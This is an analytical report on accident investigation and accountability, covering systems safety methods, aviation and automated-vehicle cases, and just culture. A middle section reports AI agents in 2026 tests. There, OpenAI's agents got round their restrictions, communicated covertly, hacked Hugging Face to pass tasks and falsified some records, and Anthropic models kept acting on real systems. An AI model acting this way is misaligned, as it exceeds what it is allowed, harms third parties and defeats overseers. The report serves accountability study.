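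The system's behaviour also changes with updates. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. The company thought several changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused the problem in combination. A month later, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who tested a later version of either system might find nothing wrong.

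An agent also involves more suppliers. It consists of a model, the code that passes information to and from it, and tools that often come from other companies. Ezell and colleagues describe how an agent that writes software could fail to fix a bug because the surrounding code did not pass on all the error messages. Someone who examined only the model would miss the cause.

Supervision also becomes harder. Bainbridge worried about operators who had to monitor one process, but a person testing AI agents may start thousands at once.

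Finally, people may not agree on what counts as an accident. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, points out that everyone considers a plane that could crash unsafe, whereas the harms of AI are often contested and depend on context. One American hospital algorithm used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. An analyst would have found this hazard only after listing unequal care as a loss.

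### Using STPA before anything goes wrong

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance, to a scenario from a published sketch of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a company's precautions would keep an AI system from causing harm. The analysis produced a list of unsafe commands. Mylius concluded that STPA can identify causal factors that a less structured analysis may miss, and recommended it as a check on companies' existing methods, such as tests of what a model can do.

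The leading AI companies have all published safety frameworks, but Mylius found that none described in detail a structured way of identifying hazards. Mylius analysed a scenario on paper, so the study cannot show whether a company that used STPA would have fewer incidents.

Dobbe recommended STAMP for AI in 2022, and Delfos and colleagues (2024) applied system-safety ideas to machine learning in the public sector. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on both and reviews studies of people who build AI systems. These practitioners had trouble connecting controls on individual components to hazards in the whole system, and reported that their organisations' structures and incentives hindered them. Better diagrams would help with the first problem, but they would not give an engineer who finds a hazard the authority to delay a release.

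### The lessons of *Unsafe at any AUC*

The title refers to Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which criticised carmakers for blaming crashes on drivers and roads. AUC (area under the curve) is a common measure of a model's performance. Kroll and colleagues argue that a system that harms people is unsafe even if its model scores well, because safety depends on how components, people and organisations interact. They draw six "unlearned" lessons from earlier disasters, so called because organisations keep repeating the mistakes.

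| Lesson | Earlier case | Form it takes in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Knowledge of the *Challenger* space shuttle's temperature limits was scattered among NASA and its contractors | Companies treat test scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives work against safety | Commercial pressure at Boeing | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | The US Navy cut safety work from the overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion*, which was later lost | Companies release unfinished products that others come to depend on |
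| Bad news is unwelcome | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a worrying internal test | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Companies rely on filters in place of wider governance |
| Responsibility moves down to operators | Uber's crash in Tempe | A "human in the loop" takes on the liability |

These cases are persuasive warnings, but they do not show how often rushed or secretive organisations avoid disaster, because Kroll and colleagues selected mostly organisations that failed. Their account of Tempe is also too simple, because they treat the safety driver as a moral crumple zone without mentioning that she had broken a rule on phone use.

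Kroll and colleagues give one example of success. Large internet companies keep their services running through a discipline called site reliability engineering, in which managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept. If a service exceeds the limit, engineers can delay new features. Managers can still overrule them, but this is deliberately made difficult. It helps that downtime hurts the company itself. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they think the commitment has to come from regulation or other outside pressure.

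They consider STAMP promising for AI, but leave open whether it will work for systems that learn from examples and whether engineering terms can describe social harms. They also warn that an analysis is valid only within the boundaries its analysts set. The more detailed it is, the more likely people are to mistake a pass for proof that the system is safe. Boeing's assessment of MCAS, which relied on a poorly tested assumption about pilots, could have given this false assurance. A regulator who receives a long STPA report on an AI system should therefore ask what it left out and who chose to leave it out.

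### How OpenAI's tests harmed another company

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during OpenAI's tests of how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some of its product safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models.

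Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were looking for ways to pass the test, and many had tasks that may have been impossible. They were supposed to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

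The dates show what people at OpenAI knew before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a test in which agents were using a message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised a shared service, and took measures to secure it |
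| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack. It told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |

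OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the communication between agents. Yet an internal team had seen it in May, and on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. In STAMP terms, the feedback existed but did not reach the people who needed it. The leaders may have had a process model in which agents had exploited a technical weakness and staff had fixed it. That would make the decision to resume easier to understand, although the compromise was itself a reason for caution.

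OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But the decision of 27 June looks bad even without hindsight, because the staff who made it already knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended. A CAST analyst would ask why it seemed reasonable to let the test continue, and whom the staff were supposed to tell. In August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

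No person could have supervised the agents by reading everything they posted. They produced more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or about nine a minute. OpenAI already had an automatic review system for its products, and when the company later ran it on some of the records, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company was testing its own software on an incident it already understood, so the result may overstate how well the system works. Still, it suggests that a usable safeguard was available but switched off, as Volvo's emergency braking was in Tempe.

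The scattered warnings fit the first lesson in *Unsafe at any AUC* well, but the model also contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round their restrictions. A company that improved its communication but not this training would still have agents inclined to get round their restrictions again.

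### Who was harmed and who answered

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained access to the systems of a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and to a user's account on another service. Hugging Face had no part in designing the tests. It discovered the attack before OpenAI did and later published its own analysis. An employee who helped write it told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may affect how people judge the machine's behaviour, but it does not reduce the harm.

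OpenAI gave a public account of what had happened, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. Bovens would also look for a forum that could question the company and reach a judgement. At first, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, came closest to being such a forum. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

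OpenAI decided what METR could investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but that virtually all the records it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore explain how the agents cooperated, but its task did not include judging why staff had let the earlier test continue.

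OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that the company removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR also admits that it knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. One commenter on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. The comparison is useful because the NTSB's findings on accountability in Tempe came largely from examining Uber's management. If Uber had limited the inquiry to the car's software, the public might never have learned about the unwatched recordings.

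METR also had a problem that may become common. The records were so long that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The researchers thus became operators in a human-machine team themselves, with the usual difficulty of checking its output. About 7 per cent of the records they evaluated also contained small-scale falsifications by the agents under investigation.

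Public authorities have stronger powers. In the last week of August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. In such an inquiry, officials could ask about the decisions outside METR's scope.

### When a contractor runs the test

Anthropic reported on 30 July that its Claude models had reached the live systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, according to a summary by TechFeed, a Japanese technology news aggregator. Irregular, an outside company, operated the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

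The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In STAMP terms, Anthropic had given them a process model that did not match the environment. This mismatch does not fully explain their behavior, because one model continued its task after its reasoning indicated that it had probably reached a real system. The models were also running without Anthropic's standard monitoring or its misuse filters.

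"Configuration error" describes the fault but not who was responsible for it. Irregular operated the environment, but that alone does not establish who had set up the connection, who had promised that it would be closed, or who had to check before the tests began. Under Greenwood and Sommerville's responsibility modelling, these would be three separate duties, and investigators would ask each company who held them. If each company assumed that the other was checking, both could have followed their own procedures and still left the connection open. The case would be much simpler if the contract gave the job to one of them. In September, Anthropic asked METR to investigate. To establish who held each duty, investigators would need the contract and the messages between the two companies as well as the models' records.

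### What an investigator should ask for

Ezell and colleagues propose three groups of causes for incidents involving AI agents:

- system factors, such as training, standing instructions and the surrounding code;
- contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information available;
- cognitive errors, meaning failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

OpenAI's case has all three. Training had rewarded the wrong behaviour, some tasks may have had no solution, and agents adopted goals from other agents' messages. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep activity logs, system documentation, and information about the agent's tools, and give investigators access on request. Existing databases of AI incidents usually lack this material because they rely largely on public information and voluntary reports.

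Their approach is partly based on HFACS, but none of the three groups is specifically about management. An investigator could record the impossible tasks as a contextual factor without asking who approved the test or who received the warnings. Adding the upper levels of an AcciMap would correct this.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports a similar proposal from METR, which wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or reviewing the work. Investigators would mainly ask what "motives" lay behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The answers would help engineers change the model, but a forum would also have to ask about the people who ran it.

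### What signed records can establish

Ordinary software logs often cannot prove who wrote an entry or that no entries are missing. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a system in which every agent signs each message and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The messages go into a record that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. Human supervisors can sign and cite messages in the same way.

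After an accident, the software first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then calculates a degree of responsibility for the rest, using a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is a smallest set of messages that would have to change to prevent the harm, and W is the set of any other messages the calculation must hold fixed. The software checks the result by rerunning the events without the supposed cause.

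Suppose two agents in a warehouse each order a robot into an aisle where somebody is working, and either order alone would have been enough to cause the injury that follows. Both orders would have to change to prevent the injury, so X contains two messages, W is empty, and each agent has a degree of 1/2. The software then checks whether each agent broke a duty that the organisation registered in advance. An agent that broke none would count as involved but not culpable.

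Du and Chen tested this on groups of language models that solved school mathematics problems, with some faults introduced deliberately. They measured the error in how each method divided responsibility, compared with the correct division. The error was 0.589 for a language model acting as judge and 0.159 for the version of Audita that did not see the correct answers. The Shapley value, a standard method for dividing credit, had an error of 0.223 but did better than Audita on the weakest model tested. In 300 simulated robot accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita assigned no blame. The language-model judges always named somebody, even though "none" was an option, so investigators who ask a chatbot who was at fault can expect a name even when nobody was.

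The correct answers used to test Audita came from much the same theory of responsibility that it uses. Its good results therefore show that it applies the theory accurately, but not whether a court would accept it. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, not the causes, the finding on culpability changed in about 70 per cent of cases. Whoever writes the list of duties, which in a factory could be the company that sold the robots, therefore has a great deal of influence over who gets blamed. Du and Chen intend the result to inform legal judgement, not replace it.

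Audita also assumes that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel. OpenAI's agents broke that assumption by using a channel that nobody had intended for messages. A signature proves who sent a message, but the message may still be false. Exact reruns require fixed software and model versions. On a commercial service that does not provide them, Audita can only estimate the probability that a change would have prevented the harm.

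Even with a complete record, an investigator could answer only part of the question at OpenAI. If the on-call staff had signed their advice of 27 June, the investigator could see who had let the test continue, but not whether they were following a policy, whether anyone was pressing for results, or whether they had any way to warn the people who resumed the tests ten days later. Kroll and colleagues observe that software tools automatically save every version of the code, while companies record changes in goals and requirements haphazardly, if at all. A forum would have learned more about the organisation from a short written reason for the advice, with the names of the people who received it, than from most of the 70,000 messages.

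## Whether explaining an accident excuses those involved

Suppose OpenAI's on-call staff had written down why they let the test continue on 27 June. They might have cited a policy or a deadline, and whoever set it would have had reasons too. Critics of systems-based analysis fear that an investigator who keeps asking why will find a good explanation for each person's actions and end up holding no one accountable for the harm.

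### The objection step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. Conditions set by other people explain every decision that contributed to the accident.
2. If such conditions explain a decision, they excuse the person who made it.
3. Everyone who contributed therefore has an excuse.
4. A person with an excuse is not accountable, so nobody is accountable.

The opening claim is partly true. Other people's decisions nearly always help explain what someone did, but they seldom leave that person only one option. Uber's wish to run more cars explains why Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the test car in Tempe, but she could still have put her phone away. A critic might reply that a complete explanation would also include her character and upbringing, leaving no room for choice. The same argument would excuse burglars as well, and it raises an old problem about free will that accident analysis does not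 make worse.

The argument fails because an explanation excuses someone only if it shows that one of Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame is missing. The defence analyst's explanation would do this if the analyst had ten seconds per item and could not see the basis of the recommendations. Other explanations strengthen the case for blame. If a manager cut a safety test short to earn a bonus, that motive explains the decision and is also a reason to blame the manager.

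A causal role in an accident does not prove guilt. Du and Chen describe an attack in which a malicious software agent issues a harmful command whenever a particular well-behaved agent sends a message. The message is then a cause of the harm, because the malicious agent would not have issued the command without it. Their system should not find the well-behaved agent culpable, because that agent breached no duty. The system can also report that an agent breached a duty but that the breach made no difference.

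If context excused people, it would also excuse those at the top. Wong and Pawlicki think explaining people's actions by their context reduces the potential for blame, and they apply the same reasoning to managers. A regulator could cite its limited budget, and a minister could cite pressure from voters. Anyone who wants to move blame from the operator to the organisation therefore needs a better reason than the operator's difficult circumstances.

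A manager usually has weeks to decide, access to reports from many shifts and the power to change the work, whereas the Watchkeeper crew had nine seconds. These differences matter because they affect what each person could foresee and do, but they do not always favour the operator. A safety officer with no budget and no access to the board may have had less choice than an experienced captain.

The last step is wrong because accountability, in Bovens's sense, is not the same as blame. Even someone with a perfect excuse has to present it to a forum, which has to test it.

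### How people use the system as cover

The argument fails logically, but organisations may still use systems language to avoid answering for what they did. *Conflicts between Learning and Accountability in Patient Safety* (Woods, 2005) quotes the chair of a nursing board who complained that "you can't blame an inanimate thing". Woods, an engineer who studies how people work with complex technology, defends the systems approach but acknowledges this problem. Because accidents have several causes, each party can argue that someone else's contribution was the important one. Pointing to all the causes at once can also reduce the consequences for any one party, and the public may conclude that no organisation has to answer for the accident.

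According to Woods, software developers credit the software when results are good, but after an accident they say that it was only optional or a backup and that the people using it were erratic. An investigator could check whether the company described the software to buyers as optional or a backup before the accident.

The accidents in this report do not show whether systems analysis makes such evasion more common. Few people in the middle ranks of Boeing or Uber had to explain themselves in public, but prosecutors' decisions and private settlements contributed a lot to that. Analyzing only the actions of the pilots and the safety driver would hardly have led to more managers being held accountable.

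### Why safety investigators stay away from blame

Aviation handles the conflict by giving prevention and blame to different bodies. The main international rules are in Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes paragraph 3.1, which makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and adds that "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) states that any proceedings to assign blame or liability must be separate from the safety investigation.

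The annex therefore allows courts to judge those involved but bars the investigator from doing so, mainly so that pilots, engineers and managers will speak freely. A separate investigator can also fully examine a badly designed display even if nobody broke a law in designing it. CAST's warning against focusing on blame has a similar purpose. Britain has adopted the same separation for its inspectors of automated vehicles.

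Countries differ over how much of an accident investigation a court may use. The U.S. Code bars NTSB reports from lawsuits for damages, but *§ 835.2 Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations limits the bar to reports containing the board's conclusions and allows factual reports by its investigators. A family suing over the Tempe crash could therefore have used the record of how the software classified Elaine Herzberg, but not the board's finding that Uber had an inadequate safety culture. The family would have had to pay an expert to reach that conclusion independently. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes how a federal court in Washington State threw out parts of an expert's statement because they relied on an NTSB report.

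English courts are more willing to admit accident reports as evidence. In May 2011, Scott Hoyle crashed a Tiger Moth biplane, killing his passenger, Mr Rogers. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the British equivalent of the NTSB's aviation staff, concluded that the aircraft had begun a loop too low for Hoyle to recover from the spin that followed. When Rogers's family sued, Hoyle tried to keep the report out of court, but the judge, Leggatt (2013), ruled in *Rogers v Hoyle* that it was admissible.

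The Court of Appeal agreed in March 2014, although the Department for Transport and the airlines' trade association warned that the ruling would harm future investigations. According to the law firm HFW's briefing, *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision upholds admissibility of accident investigation reports* (2014), the court reasoned that many claimants cannot afford their own expert evidence, and that lawyers had long used published reports to prepare their cases with no apparent harm to the AAIB's work. The trial judge decides how much weight the report deserves and is not bound by its findings.

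### What families and courts can lose

The rules are much stricter for the recordings and statements behind a report. On 22 August 2015, a Hawker Hunter jet crashed on a main road during an airshow at Shoreham in West Sussex, killing 11 men. The AAIB concluded that the pilot, Andrew Hill, had flown too low and too slowly during a manoeuvre, according to BBC News' *Shoreham air crash inquests*. In 2016 the High Court allowed the police to have the cockpit film. The court refused them Hill's statements to investigators and the results of later tests, as Wadsworth (2016) reports in *Police denied access to Shoreham airshow crash pilot's statements*. A jury saw the film and acquitted Hill of manslaughter in 2019.

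The coroner then had to establish how the 11 men had died. Hill gave her a doctor's report suggesting that his brain had been short of oxygen. To judge whether this explanation was credible, she asked for the film, the experts' reports on it and the trial transcripts. Hill and some of the families supported her. In 2022 the High Court refused her request, although she and some of the bereaved had already watched the film from the public gallery.

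UK Inquest Law Blog's *A Coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation*, written by the coroner's lawyers, explains the ruling. By law, the benefits of disclosure had to outweigh its likely harm to this or any future safety investigation. The court accepted evidence from the AAIB and the pilots' union that disclosure could have a "chilling effect" on cooperation, and thought that pilots might stop fitting cameras. It gave little weight to the medical report, whose author was a children's cancer specialist and a friend of Hill's.

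An earlier case allowed the coroner to reopen the cause of the crash only if there was evidence that the AAIB's investigation was incomplete, flawed or deficient, and she wanted the film partly to find out whether it was. Not having the film may have made little difference in this case, because the AAIB had already reviewed the question of impairment after the trial and found no significant new evidence. It would matter more if investigators had missed something, because the coroner could not see the records that could reveal it.

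The court's point about cameras is weaker for automated vehicles and AI agents, which create logs without anyone deciding to fit a camera. An operator cannot stop a car from recording its own braking, but the company that designs the system can decide to record less. A rule that releases the logs to courts would therefore need to come with a rule on what the company must record.

### Whether fear of punishment keeps people quiet

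The case for separation depends on a claim about how people behave, and the courts had little direct evidence for it. In 2022 the evidence of a chilling effect came from investigators and pilots, who wanted the records protected. The reassurance in 2014 was not much better supported, because an omission by a witness leaves no trace.

Researchers on patient safety mostly agree that blame suppresses information. Woods writes that the threat of punishment makes people defensive and drives out information about system weaknesses. Even critics of the no-blame approach partly agree. Claims Journal's *Preventing Medical Errors* (2009) quotes Peter Pronovost, a patient safety expert who wants more enforcement, as saying that a decade of not blaming individuals "went a long way to encourage the disclosure of medical errors".

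A 2001 Danish law allowed air traffic controllers to report their mistakes in confidence and without penalty. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. However, the law also made it an offence not to report, so reduced fear of punishment may explain only part of the increase.

Counting reports is also a poor test, since a rise could mean more honesty or more incidents. Comparing the reports with a separate record is better. Suppose radar detects 100 cases in which aircraft came too close, and controllers report 20 of them. After a change of policy, radar detects 90 and controllers report 45 of those. The reporting rate has risen from 20 to 50 per cent, while incidents have become rarer. Systems that log their own behaviour make this comparison easier. Uber could have compared operators' reports of phone use with its camera recordings, but nobody watched the recordings.

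### When people ignore a rule they could have followed

Two American doctors, Wachter and Pronovost, argued in *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (2009) for penalties when staff repeatedly ignore established safety rules. Robert Wachter explained their reasoning in *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (The Health Care Blog, 2009). At most hospitals, staff cleaned their hands only 30 to 70 per cent of the times they should have, even where gel dispensers were every few feet. Wachter's hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his discharge notes, but he could have gone five years without cleaning his hands and faced no consequences.

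Wachter and Pronovost accepted that well-meaning people commit most errors and that punishing them does not help. They treated "no blame" as a tool for making care safer that should be set aside where it does not work. They had found no hospital that enforced meaningful penalties for habitual violations. They also warned that if doctors would not discipline each other, regulators and legislators would, more crudely.

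Their argument has a gap, because the absence of penalties does not show that penalties would work. A comment under the blog post describes a hospital whose chief executive confronted staff caught with unwashed hands, after which compliance rose from 7 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent. This is only an anecdote, and the rise may have come more from staff being seen and having to explain themselves than from punishment.

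Those who impose sanctions also assume that staff can follow the rule. Woods describes a nuclear power plant that, after Three Mile Island, required workers to follow every written procedure exactly. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Workers could not always do the job properly by following them, but risked punishment if they departed from them and the result was bad. Woods calls this a double bind, in which people have responsibility for an outcome without enough authority to control it. People in this position often do the work one way and document it another, which hides problems that managers need to know about.

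Woods's double bind and the case for sanctions can be reconciled. The ban on phones in Uber's cars was clear, well known and possible to obey, so Wachter and Pronovost would punish conduct like Vasquez's. An analyst with ten seconds per item is in a double bind, and a penalty would teach the analyst only to press "accept" and record that a check took place. Even in Vasquez's case, a harsher penalty would have added little while managers so rarely watched the recordings.

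### Dekker and Leveson's defence of the systems approach

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, and Nancy Leveson deny that their approach excuses individuals. In *The systems approach to medicine* (2015), they argue that every part of a system has its own responsibilities. Surgeons must operate safely, and others must make sure that surgeons have what they need. Their example is a New Zealand surgeon whom prosecutors charged over several patients' deaths. He had been operating with medical students as assistants because no competent help was available. They argue that prosecuting him did nothing about the shortage, which would have affected almost any surgeon who worked there.

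They also see incompetence as a problem for the system. Airlines test pilots throughout their careers and can remove those who fail, rather than relying on pilots to notice that their own skills have declined. An individual therefore faces a real consequence when they fail a test, rather than after someone has died.

Dekker and Leveson are less convincing when they cite the many healthcare workers who suffer after harming a patient as evidence of how much accountability those workers assume. That distress is real, but a family cannot learn what happened from a surgeon's private guilt, and no forum can question it.

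Dekker and Leveson defended the systems approach in response to a newspaper article by Philip Levitt, a retired neurosurgeon. They argued that hospitals mistake checklists and standard procedures for a systems approach, so poor results from these do not count against it. This is fair as long as they specify in advance what a hospital must do to qualify. Otherwise, they could dismiss any hospital with bad results as one that had never really tried the approach. Levitt replied in *Challenging the systems approach*, whose subtitle asks why rates of harm to patients are not improving. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, still relies on the approach's record in aviation and other industries, and describes how it could reduce harm in healthcare.

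### Just culture and its restorative version

A just culture tries to encourage openness by protecting people who report honest errors, while still punishing recklessness. In a common version, developed by the engineer and lawyer David Marx, managers console someone who made a slip, coach someone who took a risk without recognising it, and punish someone who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. The outcome is not supposed to affect the choice, so two operators who look at their phones for the same reason should receive the same treatment, even if only one hits somebody.

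Dekker and Leveson credit just culture programmes with encouraging reporting in aviation, but they give no figures. They add that it matters who decides which category applies and whether that person knows how the work is done. The Health Foundation's *Personal accountability in healthcare* (2012) asks whether outside bodies or the professions should enforce personal accountability. Colleagues understand the work better than outsiders but may protect each other. An employer that judges its operator may be judging an act that its own staffing or design made likely.

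In a restorative just culture, people first ask who was hurt, what they need, and whose job it is to provide it. The people hurt may include staff. Those involved meet, explain what happened and agree on how to repair the harm. This can be harder than paying a fine because a doctor, for example, has to face the patient's family.

Mersey Care, a health service trust in the Liverpool area, adopted the restorative approach in 2016. An evaluation published in 2019 found fewer suspensions and dismissals and more reports of adverse events, and estimated the economic benefit at about £2.5 million. Dekker was one of the evaluators. The study compared the trust mainly with its own past, so other changes may have contributed to these results. The results do not establish whether patients became safer.

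### Making each level answer for what it will change

Forward-looking accountability requires each level to explain what it will change after an accident, and to answer later for whether it did. After investigating the Tempe crash, for example, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, require companies testing automated cars on public roads to submit safety self-assessments, which had been voluntary until then.

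| What a tracker should record | This recommendation |
|---|---|
| Who must answer | The Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes NHTSA |
| Deadline for the answer | 90 days after receiving the recommendation |
| What the answer must contain | Whether the department will adopt the recommendation fully, partly or not at all, with reasons for any refusal |
| Who judges the answer | The NTSB, which publicly classifies responses as acceptable or unacceptable |
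| Evidence that the change happened | A binding rule, and the assessments that companies submit under it |
| What happens after a refusal | The NTSB cannot compel the department, but Congress can question the Secretary or change the law |

The record has to be specific enough for readers to distinguish the recommended change from a similar one. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. These reports give the regulator useful feedback only after a crash, whereas a company would have to explain its precautions beforehand in a self-assessment. If a tracker recorded only "reporting improved", readers couldn't tell which of these changes had been made.

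Enforcement is the weak point because the 90-day deadline applies to the Secretary, and a private company such as Uber has no equivalent duty to respond. Regulators could close this gap by making permission to test depend on a company's response to earlier recommendations. They would also have to check that any resulting changes worked, since a company can write a safety plan without anyone reading it.

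Woods suggests judging any new system of accountability by asking, among other things, whether it improves the flow of information, reduces double binds, and includes the people who design the software. Requiring self-assessments would do well on the last question, because the company would have to explain its design as well as its driver's conduct.

Focusing on preventing future accidents still leaves room for blame. A manager who has accepted a recommendation in writing knows about the danger, has a clear duty to act and has agreed that acting is possible. If the manager does nothing and the same accident happens again, most of the excuses that might have worked the first time no longer apply.

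### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Hospitals could test whether Wachter and Pronovost are right about penalties by introducing them at some sites before others, while observers measured hand-washing and the share of known incidents that staff reported. If hand-washing increased and reporting held steady, Woods's warning would be less convincing for simple rules like hand-washing. If reporting fell sharply, Wachter and Pronovost would have to give up their claim that penalties save lives, or show that the extra hand-washing was worth more than the lost reports. A similar trial could test Levitt's dispute with Dekker and Leveson if both sides first agreed on what a systems approach requires.

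Other disagreements would remain after any such trial. Some people think a reckless operator deserves punishment even if it prevents nothing, while others think punishment is justified only by its effects. People also disagree about what bereaved families are owed. Knowing the exact size of the chilling effect would not settle how much the Shoreham families should have had to give up for the safety of future passengers.

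## How courts and statutes divide accountability

Courts have to decide cases while those disagreements continue. A criminal court decides whether a person or company is guilty, and a civil court decides who pays for the harm. Legislators can assign duties before an accident happens, so that people know who will be accountable for what.

### The loss of Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew. It had been cruising at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the external sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable airspeed readings. The captain was resting, so two copilots had to fly by hand, at night and near a storm.

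One of the pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the ocean about four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

The stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but neither copilot mentioned it. It then stopped because the computers rejected speed readings below 60 knots as invalid. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The alarm therefore sounded when the crew began to correct the problem and stopped when they made it worse.

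In its 2012 final report, the BEA, France's air accident investigator, found that the crew made inappropriate control inputs, did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and did not recognise the stall. It also found that pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, and that the cockpit did not clearly display the disagreement between readings that the computers had detected.

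In *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure* (2016), Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton objected to the focus on the crew. They treated awareness as spread across the pilots and the instruments, each of which holds different information and has to pass it on. On this view, the whole system lost track of what was happening because information passed between its parts inadequately or not at all. That explains the pilots' confusion better than carelessness does. But the analysis concentrates on the flight itself, and a court also has to ask who should have supplied the missing information, and when.

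### Why an appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus

French courts reached conflicting decisions in the case. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, but in 2021 a higher court sent both companies to trial for involuntary manslaughter. A criminal court acquitted them in April 2023. After a second trial in the autumn of 2025, the Paris appeal court convicted them on 21 May 2026. It fined each company €225,000, the maximum, according to the court's summary (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

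The appeal court found six acts of negligence, which Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists.

| Company | Negligence | What the court thought could otherwise have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | The cockpit display had no general message explaining the origin of the failure | The crew could have reacted correctly |
| Airbus | It had not introduced its stall recovery procedure | The crew could have recovered, which experts thought was still possible at 35,000 feet |
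| Airbus | It rated the sensor failure "major" when it should have been "hazardous" | The European regulator could have ordered corrective action, and the aircraft could have been out of service |
| Airbus | It kept quiet and delayed when it should have informed airlines | Airlines could have improved their training earlier |
| Air France | Its training did not prepare crews for this situation | The crew could have reacted correctly |
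| Air France | It made too little use of its crews' reports of icing in 2008 and 2009 | Pilots could have learned what they needed to know |

The two courts disagreed mainly about causation. The court that acquitted the companies in 2023 had also found carelessness and negligence, and held them liable under civil law, but it saw no certain causal link between their conduct and the crash. According to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris*, a news agency report that quotes the judgment, the appeal court thought this reasoning left out the causal chain. Under French case law, a company can be guilty if its fault contributed to the harm, even if that fault was not the only cause. The appeal judges therefore considered the faults together, as negligence that had accumulated over time.

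They called each contribution "indirect but certain". "Certain" refers to whether the fault contributed, not to how much. "Indirect" matters because, under the French Penal Code, an individual who indirectly causes a death is guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety duty or committed an especially serious fault. For a company, ordinary negligence is enough, so it is much easier to convict a manufacturer than one of its managers. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son in the crash, told the Associated Press that he wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time, WTOP reports.

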